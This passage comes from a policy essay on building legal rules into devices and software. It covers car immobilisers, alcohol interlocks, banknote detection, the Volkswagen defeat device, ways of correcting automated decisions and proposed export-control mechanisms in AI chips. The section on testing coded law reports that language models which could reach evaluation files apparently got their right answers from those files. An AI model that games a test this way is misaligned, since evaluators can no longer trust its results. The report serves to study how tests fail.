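Only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 American model lines had immobilisers as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. After social media videos showed how to steal the cars without them, theft claims for the most vulnerable ones reached 37 per 1,000 insured cars a year, while the average for all makes stayed below three. The companies offered a software update in February 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) reports 46% fewer theft claims for updated cars than for others, but 50% more vandalism claims, possibly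 because thieves broke in before they found that the car wouldn't start. By the end of 2024, Hyundai had updated only 41% of the eligible cars.

Thieves have also learned to get around immobilisers. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, some thieves could reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. More recently, gangs have used devices that exploit keyless entry systems. A British police spokesperson quoted in NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* believes that these devices are involved in most recent vehicle thefts in the UK. A 2026 law makes it a crime to make, possess or supply them, as Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reports. The law resembles the American ban on tools for breaking copyright locks, but far fewer people have a lawful use for a signal repeater that can open a car than for a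 program that unlocks a tractor.

Building codes can have similar effects. The Netherlands has required burglary-resistant windows and doors in new homes since 1999. According to Vollaard and van Ours (2011), this reduced the share of new homes burgled each year from 1.1% to 0.8%.

### A breath test before driving

An alcohol ignition interlock makes a driver blow into a sensor and keeps the car from starting if she has drunk too much. It requires further tests while she drives, so having a sober friend blow once isn't enough. Courts and licensing agencies mostly impose interlocks on people who have already driven drunk.

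*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) followed 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland who were getting their licences back. The state restricted about half of them, chosen at random, to cars with an ignition interlock for a year. During that year, 2.4% of this group committed another alcohol offence, compared with 6.7% of the others. The programme achieved this even though more than a third of the group never installed the device; some had no car, and others' licences stayed suspended.

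In the year after the restriction ended, 3.5% of the interlock group and 2.6% of the control group reoffended. The interlock group's rate had risen from 2.4%, but that rise could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that drivers went back to their old habits once the device was gone. The gap between the groups closed mainly because the control group's rate fell so far. Beck and colleagues suggest that chronic offenders who are going to relapse tend to do so in the first year. If so, the interlock restrained them when the risk was highest.

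A review of eleven trials, *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (2004), likewise found fewer repeat offences while the device was fitted but no evidence of a lasting benefit. However, in a second randomised trial in Maryland, *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers* (2011), Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues assigned 1,927 repeat offenders to two years with the restriction or to the usual treatment. Those with the restriction had a 36% lower risk of another offence during the programme and a 26% lower risk in the two years afterwards. The longer restriction may explain the lasting benefit, but no trial has compared the two lengths directly.

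Some states keep the ignition interlock on until the driver has complied with its rules for a set time. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports repeat-offence rates of 1.7% and 3.7% in two states with this requirement and 5.6% and 6% in two without it. The four states differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether the requirement reduces repeat offences.

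The evidence that alcohol interlocks reduce crashes is less certain. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) found 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes where states required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving than where they had no such law. States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of this. An overview of earlier reviews, *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, lists no reduction in alcohol-related crashes from interlocks.

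### A banknote that the software refuses

Colour copiers and image software can block the copying of banknotes because central banks print machine-readable marks on them. One mark is a pattern of five small rings, repeated across the note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified it in 2002 when he worked out why a colour copier rejected banknotes. Image software looks for a different mark, a digital watermark made of slight changes spread through the note's artwork. When the software finds it, it stops the copying and alerts the user, according to Currency News.

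The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, made up of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities (*About CBCDG*), runs the watermark system. By the group's own account, the governors of the main industrial countries' central banks approved the system's development in 2000, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. Adobe built the detector into its image editor, Photoshop, in October 2003. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that central banks gave companies the code for free, but that the US Federal Reserve would not say how many companies used it.

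Some people have lawful reasons to copy part of a banknote, such as illustrating an article, and several countries permit this within limits. The software can't distinguish an illustrator from a counterfeiter, but the illustrator sees immediately that it has blocked the copy and can usually get a suitable picture elsewhere.

Central banks have published very little that would let outsiders estimate how much counterfeiting banknote detection prevents. They describe losses from counterfeiting as generally limited, but holograms, special paper and alert shopkeepers could also account for that. Their contract for the watermark runs until 2029, so they presumably think it is worth paying for, though that is much weaker evidence than a trial. Banknote detection has caused little visible harm and may have reduced counterfeiting.

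### Software that recognised its own test

Volkswagen's diesel cars broke a rule that seemed ideal for a machine to apply. American law limited the nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in a car's exhaust, and engine software controlled how much of these gases the car removed. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen's software used the predictability of emissions tests to detect them. It monitored signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. When the signs matched a test, the software ran the exhaust controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which made some parts last longer.

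In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable instruments in cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software known in law as a "defeat device". About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

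The company the rule restrained had also written the code, so nobody had to break into the control. Regulators had checked how the software behaved during a test and assumed it behaved the same way elsewhere.

### Which features separate success from failure?

The cases that worked suggest five conditions for success. The table applies them to Volkswagen and to two systems with a poor record, film locks and Italy's Piracy Shield.

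| Condition | Immobiliser | Interlock | Banknote detection | Volkswagen | Film locks | Piracy Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can measure what the rule is about | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawful exceptions are rare | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| A wrong refusal is cheap and soon noticed | Usually | Usually | Yes | Does not apply | Not always | No |
| Few makers have to comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
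| The owner wants the control | Yes | No | Often indifferent | The maker did not | No | No |

A rule is much easier to build in well when it depends on something a device can physically measure. Legislators had already set a blood alcohol limit before anyone built an ignition interlock, and central banks print a mark on banknotes that software can detect. A film player has no comparable measurement for deciding whether a copy is fair use. But being measurable only makes a good built-in rule possible, not likely. Volkswagen's emissions were measurable too, and the company programmed its cars to cheat the tests.

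The number of makers does little to explain where building the rule in has worked. The immobiliser spread so quickly because regulators can reach a handful of carmakers more easily than millions of drivers. But film locks, which failed, also had few makers, and the Volkswagen failure involved a single company.

The rarity of lawful exceptions is only a partial guide to how much harm a built-in rule does. The banknote detector does little harm to illustrators, who copy banknotes lawfully. Only a small share of Piracy Shield's blocks are known to have affected lawful sites, but the owners of those sites had no easy way to find out why their visitors had disappeared.

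How much harm a wrong refusal does, and how easily it is noticed, better separate the cases that worked from those that didn't. A driver whose interlock misreads her breath knows immediately and can usually try again within minutes. In Andhra Pradesh, where fingerprint smartcards reduced theft from a public programme, villagers without a card still got their money. The harm depends on who has to use the device as well as on how it works. Congress has ordered the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require technology against drunk driving in all new cars. The technology would have to work without asking the driver to blow into a device. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a drunk driver, and a sensor catches all of them but also stops 0.1% of sober drivers. About half of its refusals would then be wrong, and they would strand people who had never committed an offence. NHTSA's report to Congress,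 *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), concludes that current systems are not yet precise, fast and reliable enough, as quoted in Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*.

Whether owners support a control mainly affects how much supervision it needs. Few drivers want to disable an immobiliser, although few bought one before it became standard. Alcohol interlocks work on unwilling drivers, but only with retests, records and the threat of losing a licence. Copy protection on games earns publishers money if it holds for some weeks, even though players gain nothing from it, so a control that users don't want can still succeed if it only has to work for a short time.

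The Volkswagen case suggests a sixth condition, that someone independent of the manufacturer measures results in ordinary use. Police and insurers count stolen cars regardless of what manufacturers claim about their locks, and those counts made Hyundai and Kia's weakness obvious. No one routinely measured diesel exhaust on the road until researchers put instruments in the cars. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test in real traffic as well as in the laboratory.

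## Which ways of correcting errors work?

Appeals usually correct only a small share of a system's wrong decisions. An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person finds out about the decision, appeals, and wins. Multiplying these three chances gives the share of errors that appeals correct.

Suppose a benefits program wrongly stops 10,000 payments. If 60% of the claimants get a notice they can act on, 6,000 people can appeal. If 10% of them appeal and 70% of those win, appeals correct 420 errors, or 4.2% of the total. The percentages are illustrative, but a 10% appeal rate isn't pessimistic. In Michigan, claimants appealed about 7% of the fraud findings from the period when MiDAS made them automatically.

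| Change | Find out | Appeal | Win | Errors corrected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 70% | 420 |
| Everyone gets a proper notice | 100% | 10% | 70% | 700 |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 60% | 10% | 100% | 600 |
| Both of these | 100% | 10% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Four in ten people appeal | 60% | 40% | 70% | 1,680 |

Even if everyone affected by an error found out about it and every appeal against an error succeeded, 9,000 errors would remain, because most people still wouldn't appeal. A better notice raises the share who find out, and if it gives reasons it may also help people win. Human review and a legal right to contest a decision mainly raise the chance of winning. A delay before enforcement gives people more time to appeal. Testing, suspension and expiry dates reduce the number of errors that need an appeal, without changing any of the three percentages.

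### Reasons and records

In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed safeguards she called technological due process. Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away something like a welfare benefit. Citron wanted every automated system to keep an audit trail recording each fact, who entered it, and each rule the program applied. An agency could then tell a claimant that it had stopped her benefit because a clerk entered $2,400 of income on 3 May, and she could reply that she earned $240.

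She also wanted agencies to teach hearing officers that people tend to trust computers too much, and to require them to explain in writing how far they had relied on the program. Many systems had no audit trail for the officers to examine. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article, finds that the lack of audit trails made automated decisions hard to challenge and that judicial review was of limited value.

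The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows that a person can know about an accusation, contest it in court and still have almost no chance of winning. When Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, it also removed the branch manager's access to the relevant logs, according to Diver. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the managers needed the logs to get that evidence. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting. No judge examined the bugs directly until 2019.

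Even a good log helps correct errors only if someone who reads it has the power to act. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, discusses public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Anyone can search these logs for false certificates, and the logs show if someone has tampered with them. But in practice only browser makers such as Google can punish a company that issues a false certificate, by no longer trusting its certificates. This protects future users but does nothing for those who were already deceived.

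### Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Many laws and policies rely on a person to check what an automated system recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the research and finds that people are bad at this. They accept wrong answers. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also make decisions worse by overruling the system. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

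Explaining a program's recommendations doesn't seem to help much, and in some experiments it made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green argues that it is unreasonable for agencies to adopt a program that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

Workload and trust make human review harder still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls case-by-case review the strongest form of oversight but says it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight also depends on which outputs reach the reviewer. If a program sends people only the cases it scores with low confidence, they never see the mistakes it scores with high confidence. Caseworkers may especially trust software that applies written rules. In its analysis of one such tool, Avola, *Co-constructing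 sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that they may think the tool simply carries out the law and so cannot have the faults of a statistical model. The analysis examined what could go wrong and did not measure how caseworkers behaved.

Newer findings are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override recommendations and that some judges outperform the algorithm. It also calls the evidence on reviewers weak, because more than half of the studies in one assessment had a serious risk of bias. People give an algorithm's advice too much weight in some settings and ignore it in others after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), earlier studies don't establish whether reviewers filter out arbitrary variation in a score or let it affect their decisions.

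Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when they are made. A welfare examiner often has an easier question, such as whether a claimant earned money in March or May, and can phone the claimant to find out. This may partly explain why fewer of Michigan's fraud findings had to be reversed when an investigator had worked on the case. A reviewer is most likely to help if she can get information the program didn't have and has time to use it.

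Some designs may improve review. In some experiments, people do better if they have to make a provisional decision before they see the machine's answer. Green mainly proposes that, before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that its reviewers improve the results and then publish the evidence for public approval. This would also keep responsibility with the people who chose the system. By contrast, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation.

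### The European right to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

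Green argues that the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add an employee who approves everything, and that the right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know it.

Courts have since dealt with part of the first problem. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have been left with a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that said it had made no decision. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

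Earlier that year, an Amsterdam appeal court examined whether Uber's staff had meaningfully reviewed decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It found that the staff's part in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic. In February 2025 the Court of Justice also strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

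These rulings make it easier to win an appeal and to learn why a decision went wrong. They probably do much less to raise the appeal rate, because few people will go to court over a phone contract.

### Testing the code before people depend on it

Citron also proposed that independent policy experts write test cases with the correct answers, and that agencies run them before launch and after every policy change. Contractors had not adequately tested the welfare systems she studied in Colorado and Texas. Finding a wrong rule before launch protects everyone it would have affected, including people who would never have appealed.

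A programming language can make the rule easier to check. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language that follows the order in which lawyers write. Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes several paragraphs later. American tax law, for example, exempts the profit from selling one's main home, then caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and removes the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. In most programming languages, the coder has to rearrange these provisions. In Catala, each piece of code sits beside the paragraph it translates, and an exception can override an earlier rule as it does in the statute.

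Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could read the home-sale code by showing it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. They had introduced an error by changing a "less than or equal" sign to "greater than or equal". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had noticed the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. The test was hard because the students were reading foreign tax law, and practising specialists would probably do better. But the other five were ready to certify a program that was wrong, so a lawyer's signature on the code is weak protection against errors.

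Comparing two programs worked better. The team wrote the French family-benefit rules in Catala and compared them with OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the official benefits simulator. They found that OpenFisca omitted an exception for one-child families in overseas territories, and its maintainers corrected it without any family having to appeal. The team also proved mathematically that the central step of Catala's translation into ordinary code preserves the program's meaning, but that proof can't show that the Catala version matches the statute.

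Two programs can also agree because their programmers misread the law in the same way. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) therefore checks a coded rule against companies' annual reports. Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms various benefits, and listed companies state in these reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program that determines whether a company qualifies under the law in force for each year, and compared its results with 10,901 company reports for the fiscal years 2015 to 2023.

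The comparison showed how much an easily overlooked provision mattered. Korea changed the size limits in 2015 but let firms that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until the end of March 2018. Adding this transitional rule and a related limit on grace periods to the program raised its match with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. A coder who translated only the main text would have wrongly denied many firms their status for three years.

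The records also helped with an ambiguous sentence in the law, which leaves unclear whether a protected firm that was still too large in April 2018 then got a further three years of grace. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the companies' reports fitted the stricter reading in 130 of them. This is evidence of how firms understood the law, but a court could still reject that understanding. The companies were also assessing themselves, Bae is not a lawyer, and the split between the two readings was close until an audit corrected errors in the data.

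Past records are a reliable test of a program only if the people who made them decided correctly. If Australia had tested Robodebt against its own past debt notices, the program would have passed. The appeal tribunal's decisions would have been a much better standard to test it against.

Tests are reliable only if whoever builds the system has not seen them in advance. Bae also had language models write versions of the Korean rule, and ran the first round inside the project folder, where the models could find evaluation files. A model that had received no legal text still produced the correct revenue limit every time. When Bae isolated it and repeated the test, it did so in 60% of cases. Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately exploited their advance knowledge of emissions tests.

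### Delay, suspension and expiry

A delay before enforcement lets people object before they lose money. In 1970 the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments, because a poor family may not be able to wait for a correction. If a program decides to stop 10,000 payments of $500 a month and a fifth of those decisions are mistakes, a month's delay spares 2,000 people a month without the money, but it also pays $4 million to people who weren't entitled to it. The delay doesn't help people who never open the letter telling them their payments will stop.

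Suspending a program also protects people who never appeal. An auditor could check 200 randomly chosen decisions a month and halt the program if ten or more were wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, this rule would wrongly halt the program in less than 1% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, a monthly check would halt it more than 99% of the time. Random checks measure the error rate better than appeals do, because most people with a wrong decision never appeal and those who do aren't typical. There is little direct evidence on automatic suspension, and Michigan's director had to order the suspension there herself. An outside auditor should choose the threshold, because an agency that expects savings from a program has a reason to set it high.

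An expiry date removes a rule even if everyone has forgotten it. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs with copy protection that created security holes in customers' computers. Nobody could update the software on a disc, so the company had to recall more than seven million CDs. Diver discusses a proposal that such software should switch itself off after about three years, when the CD has earned most of its money. Expiry suits copy protection on a product with a short commercial life. It is riskier for a safety control because the danger may outlast the control. Users of the exchange Balancer, for example, were still in danger after its emergency pause had expired.

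### Correcting the case and correcting the rule

A successful appeal against an automated decision can leave the program that made it unchanged. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) distinguishes the power to appeal such a decision from the power to quash or overrule the process that produced it. With written law, a higher court can both reverse a judgment and tell lower courts to stop applying a doctrine. Sileno argues that researchers have neglected the technical means of doing either in a computer system, and that designers should build in points where people with the right authority can intervene.

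Without the second power, errors accumulate. If a faulty rule produces 1,000 wrong decisions a month and appeals correct 4.2% of them, the number of uncorrected errors grows by 958 a month, however fair the tribunal is. Robodebt's errors accumulated in this way for years after tribunal members began rejecting its method.

An agency may also keep more money by conceding appeals one at a time than by changing the rule. Suppose each of the 10,000 errors is a false debt of €1,000. If the agency loses 70% of 600 appeals, it pays back €420,000 and keeps €9.58 million, which it would lose if it changed the rule. A legislature could remove this incentive by requiring the agency either to take the question to a higher court or to stop using the rule once a tribunal has rejected the same reasoning several times.

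Correcting the rule does not undo the harm it has already done, and few people get a remedy if each of them has to appeal. By January 2024, four years after the judgment on Horizon's bugs, courts had overturned only about 100 of the more than 900 convictions. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute that May. Michigan's re-examination of its closed fraud cases also reached people who had never complained. Both remedies depended on records of who was affected, which is another reason to keep an audit trail.

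### What Diver's requirements cost

Diver's design requirements for software that controls what people can do combine many of these remedies. The software should state its purpose, pause so that users can object, give them real choices, and show them who made it and how it works. Its makers should be able to correct it after release. Above all, people must be able to contest what it does in court, with evidence a judge can understand. Diver thinks that software that meets none of these requirements is unlikely to be legitimate, and that illegitimate software should not be sold.

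These requirements take time and money, and Diver argues for them without estimating how much. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a month, an agency would need about 120 full-time staff, while auditing 200 of those decisions for two hours each would take about three. Diver also accepts that too many options confuse people. The makers of cheap internet-connected devices often can't afford years of updates. They could limit what such a device does, let it expire or arrange for someone else to maintain it. If none of these is possible, Diver would keep the device off the market.

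Some useful devices would fail if the requirements were applied as a checklist. An engine immobiliser gives the driver no choice and no pause, and few owners know how it works. Diver avoids this problem by letting the weight of each requirement depend on the software's purpose. That is sensible, but it leaves a manufacturer to decide how much delay or openness its own product needs, unless a regulator or a court reviews the decision.

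## What would follow from building rules into AI chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smuggled chips work as well as legal ones. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the many parallel calculations that AI models require, and Nvidia designs most of them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Officials cannot follow every sale, so several researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip.

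### From reporting a location to refusing a computation

Location verification is the mildest proposal. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the time the chip takes to reply shows the maximum distance it could be from the server. The chip keeps working whatever the result, and an official decides how to respond. Like a speed camera, the check can detect violations but does not prevent them.

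A usage licence goes further, because the chip runs at full speed only while the licence is valid. The licence is a short message digitally signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, and the chip slows or stops when it runs out. A chip without a network connection can't reliably track the date, so the licence can cover a fixed amount of computation instead of a month. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described this scheme in 2024 as offline licensing.

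Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would enforce almost any rule that someone can write as a program. For example, a rule might cap the computation in a single training run. The AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and block whatever the current rules forbid. If someone drilled into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the unit to erase the keys it needs to run. The rules could change after the chip is sold, and the designers want several parties to approve each change. This arrangement raises the same problems of theft, delay and deception as the administrator keys of smart contracts.

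| Proposal | What happens when someone breaks the rule | What a mistake costs a lawful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | An official gets a report | Questions, perhaps an inspection |
| Expiring licence | The chip slows or stops at the next renewal | Idle chips |
| FlexHEG | The sealed unit blocks the computation | Work that can't run at all |

Even rare mistakes would matter with the two stronger designs, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each renews its licence monthly, and each renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly failing. If the failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance of at least one each month. The owner would notice at once, unlike those using Italy's blocked addresses, but would still need somebody who could restart the chip quickly.

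### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its question, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 km. A regulator who wants proof should use the larger figure, because a smuggler might use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

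The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply means the chip can't be far away. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network.

Suppose a company registers a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore checks its location by timing its replies. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so to rule out China, a reply to a server there would have to arrive within roughly one millisecond, including the chip's computing time.

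Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS could not replace timing for locating chips, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Timing doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

The server must also know which chip has answered, so each chip signs its reply with its own secret key. A smuggler can't leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, because the computer would have to forward the question to Shenzhen, which would delay the reply. But if he extracts the key, the computer can answer by itself indefinitely. This is the same problem as with DVDs, because the key is inside a machine that the suspect owns.

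A correct location also does not identify the user. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and those chips would pass every check.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

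*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would also have to write a rule on reporting failed checks and evidence of tampering.

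The bill therefore doesn't necessarily put anything in a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, signed statements by companies and timed signals as the options. A signed statement would be the easiest to comply with and to falsify. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out that if inspectors come at "periodic" intervals rather than at random, a dishonest owner can prepare for them.

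Opponents have focused on the fear of a kill switch, a way to disable chips remotely. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, and quotes a clause from before the committee's revision. Under that clause, the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is narrower than a ban on kill switches, because it keeps the government from using the Act to demand one but doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

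The bill is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it along with two other chip bills. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and cover remote access to chips abroad.

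As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the wording could still change. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered to the House's defence bill, begins by ordering an assessment of possible mechanisms. An advocate for the bills told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%.

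### How much smuggling could location checks stop?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024 alone. Investigators have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but researchers have to guess what share of the trade these represent. Changing that guess from half to a tenth makes the estimated total five times larger.

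The trade's existence is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

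CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most careful assessment of location checks so far. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning were among those that failed on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

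Their recommendation is still cautious. Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost they call "feasible but non-trivial". But they warn that the checks have significant shortcomings, which the debate has mostly neglected. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

Failed checks can give a regulator leads on smuggled chips, but acting on those leads is harder. Suppose a million chips are abroad, smugglers have taken 50,000 of them to China, and all of those fail a check. Another 2% of the lawful chips fail because their owners are repairing or moving them. The regulator then has a list of 69,000 chips, of which 19,000 are lawful. The list is useful, especially if many of the missing chips went through the same reseller, and repeating the check would clear most lawful owners. But shutting down every chip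 on the list would idle 19,000 lawful ones, and inspectors can't enter a data centre in China to collect the smuggled ones.

### Nvidia's attempt to slow down miners

Nvidia has already tried to limit what owners do with its chips, though for commercial reasons. In 2021, Ethereum miners, who earned cryptocurrency by running calculations for the network, were buying up graphics cards intended for video games. That February, Nvidia released a card that detected the mining calculation and cut its speed roughly in half. The company said that the chip, its firmware and the driver software that lets a computer use the card all checked one another.

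Within weeks, Nvidia itself released a test driver without the limit. The company then strengthened the limiter and added it to other cards, but by that August a mining program could run the limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed. In May 2022 miners regained full speed. Four months later Ethereum abandoned mining, so the limit was no longer needed.

The limiter lasted longer than many film locks and slowed miners for over a year. A control that eventually fails could be worth having if a government only needs to delay a rival, as a game publisher needs to protect its first weeks of sales. But a few programmers found a way around the limiter that other miners could download and use without taking their cards apart.

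This history is more relevant to flexHEG than to location verification. The limiter had to recognise a particular calculation, and its opponents could change how the calculation looked. A rule about AI training would face the same difficulty, because a user could split one large run into pieces or disguise it as ordinary use of a model. Location verification avoids this difficulty because it relies on a timed signal, which needs no information about what the chip is computing.

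### The chip that fell just below the threshold

The October 2022 export rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its performance score, calculated from its speed and the length of the numbers it handled, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

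Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. Only large groups of the chips worked less efficiently as a result. The A800 complied with the rules, so even a perfect lock that enforced the 2022 threshold would have allowed it.

Officials took a year to close the gap. In October 2023 they dropped the data-exchange test and tightened the remaining rules, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China too. By December 2026 the policy had partly loosened, and the government was considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to Faisal.

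The legal limit moved several times in four years, in both directions, and data centres may use a chip for longer than that. A chip with the 2022 rule fixed in its circuits would now be enforcing a repealed law. An updatable chip avoids this, but whoever controls the updates can change what thousands of customers may do with machines they have paid for.

### The Clipper chip and the fear of added powers

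Americans have argued before about building a government mechanism into a chip. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen.

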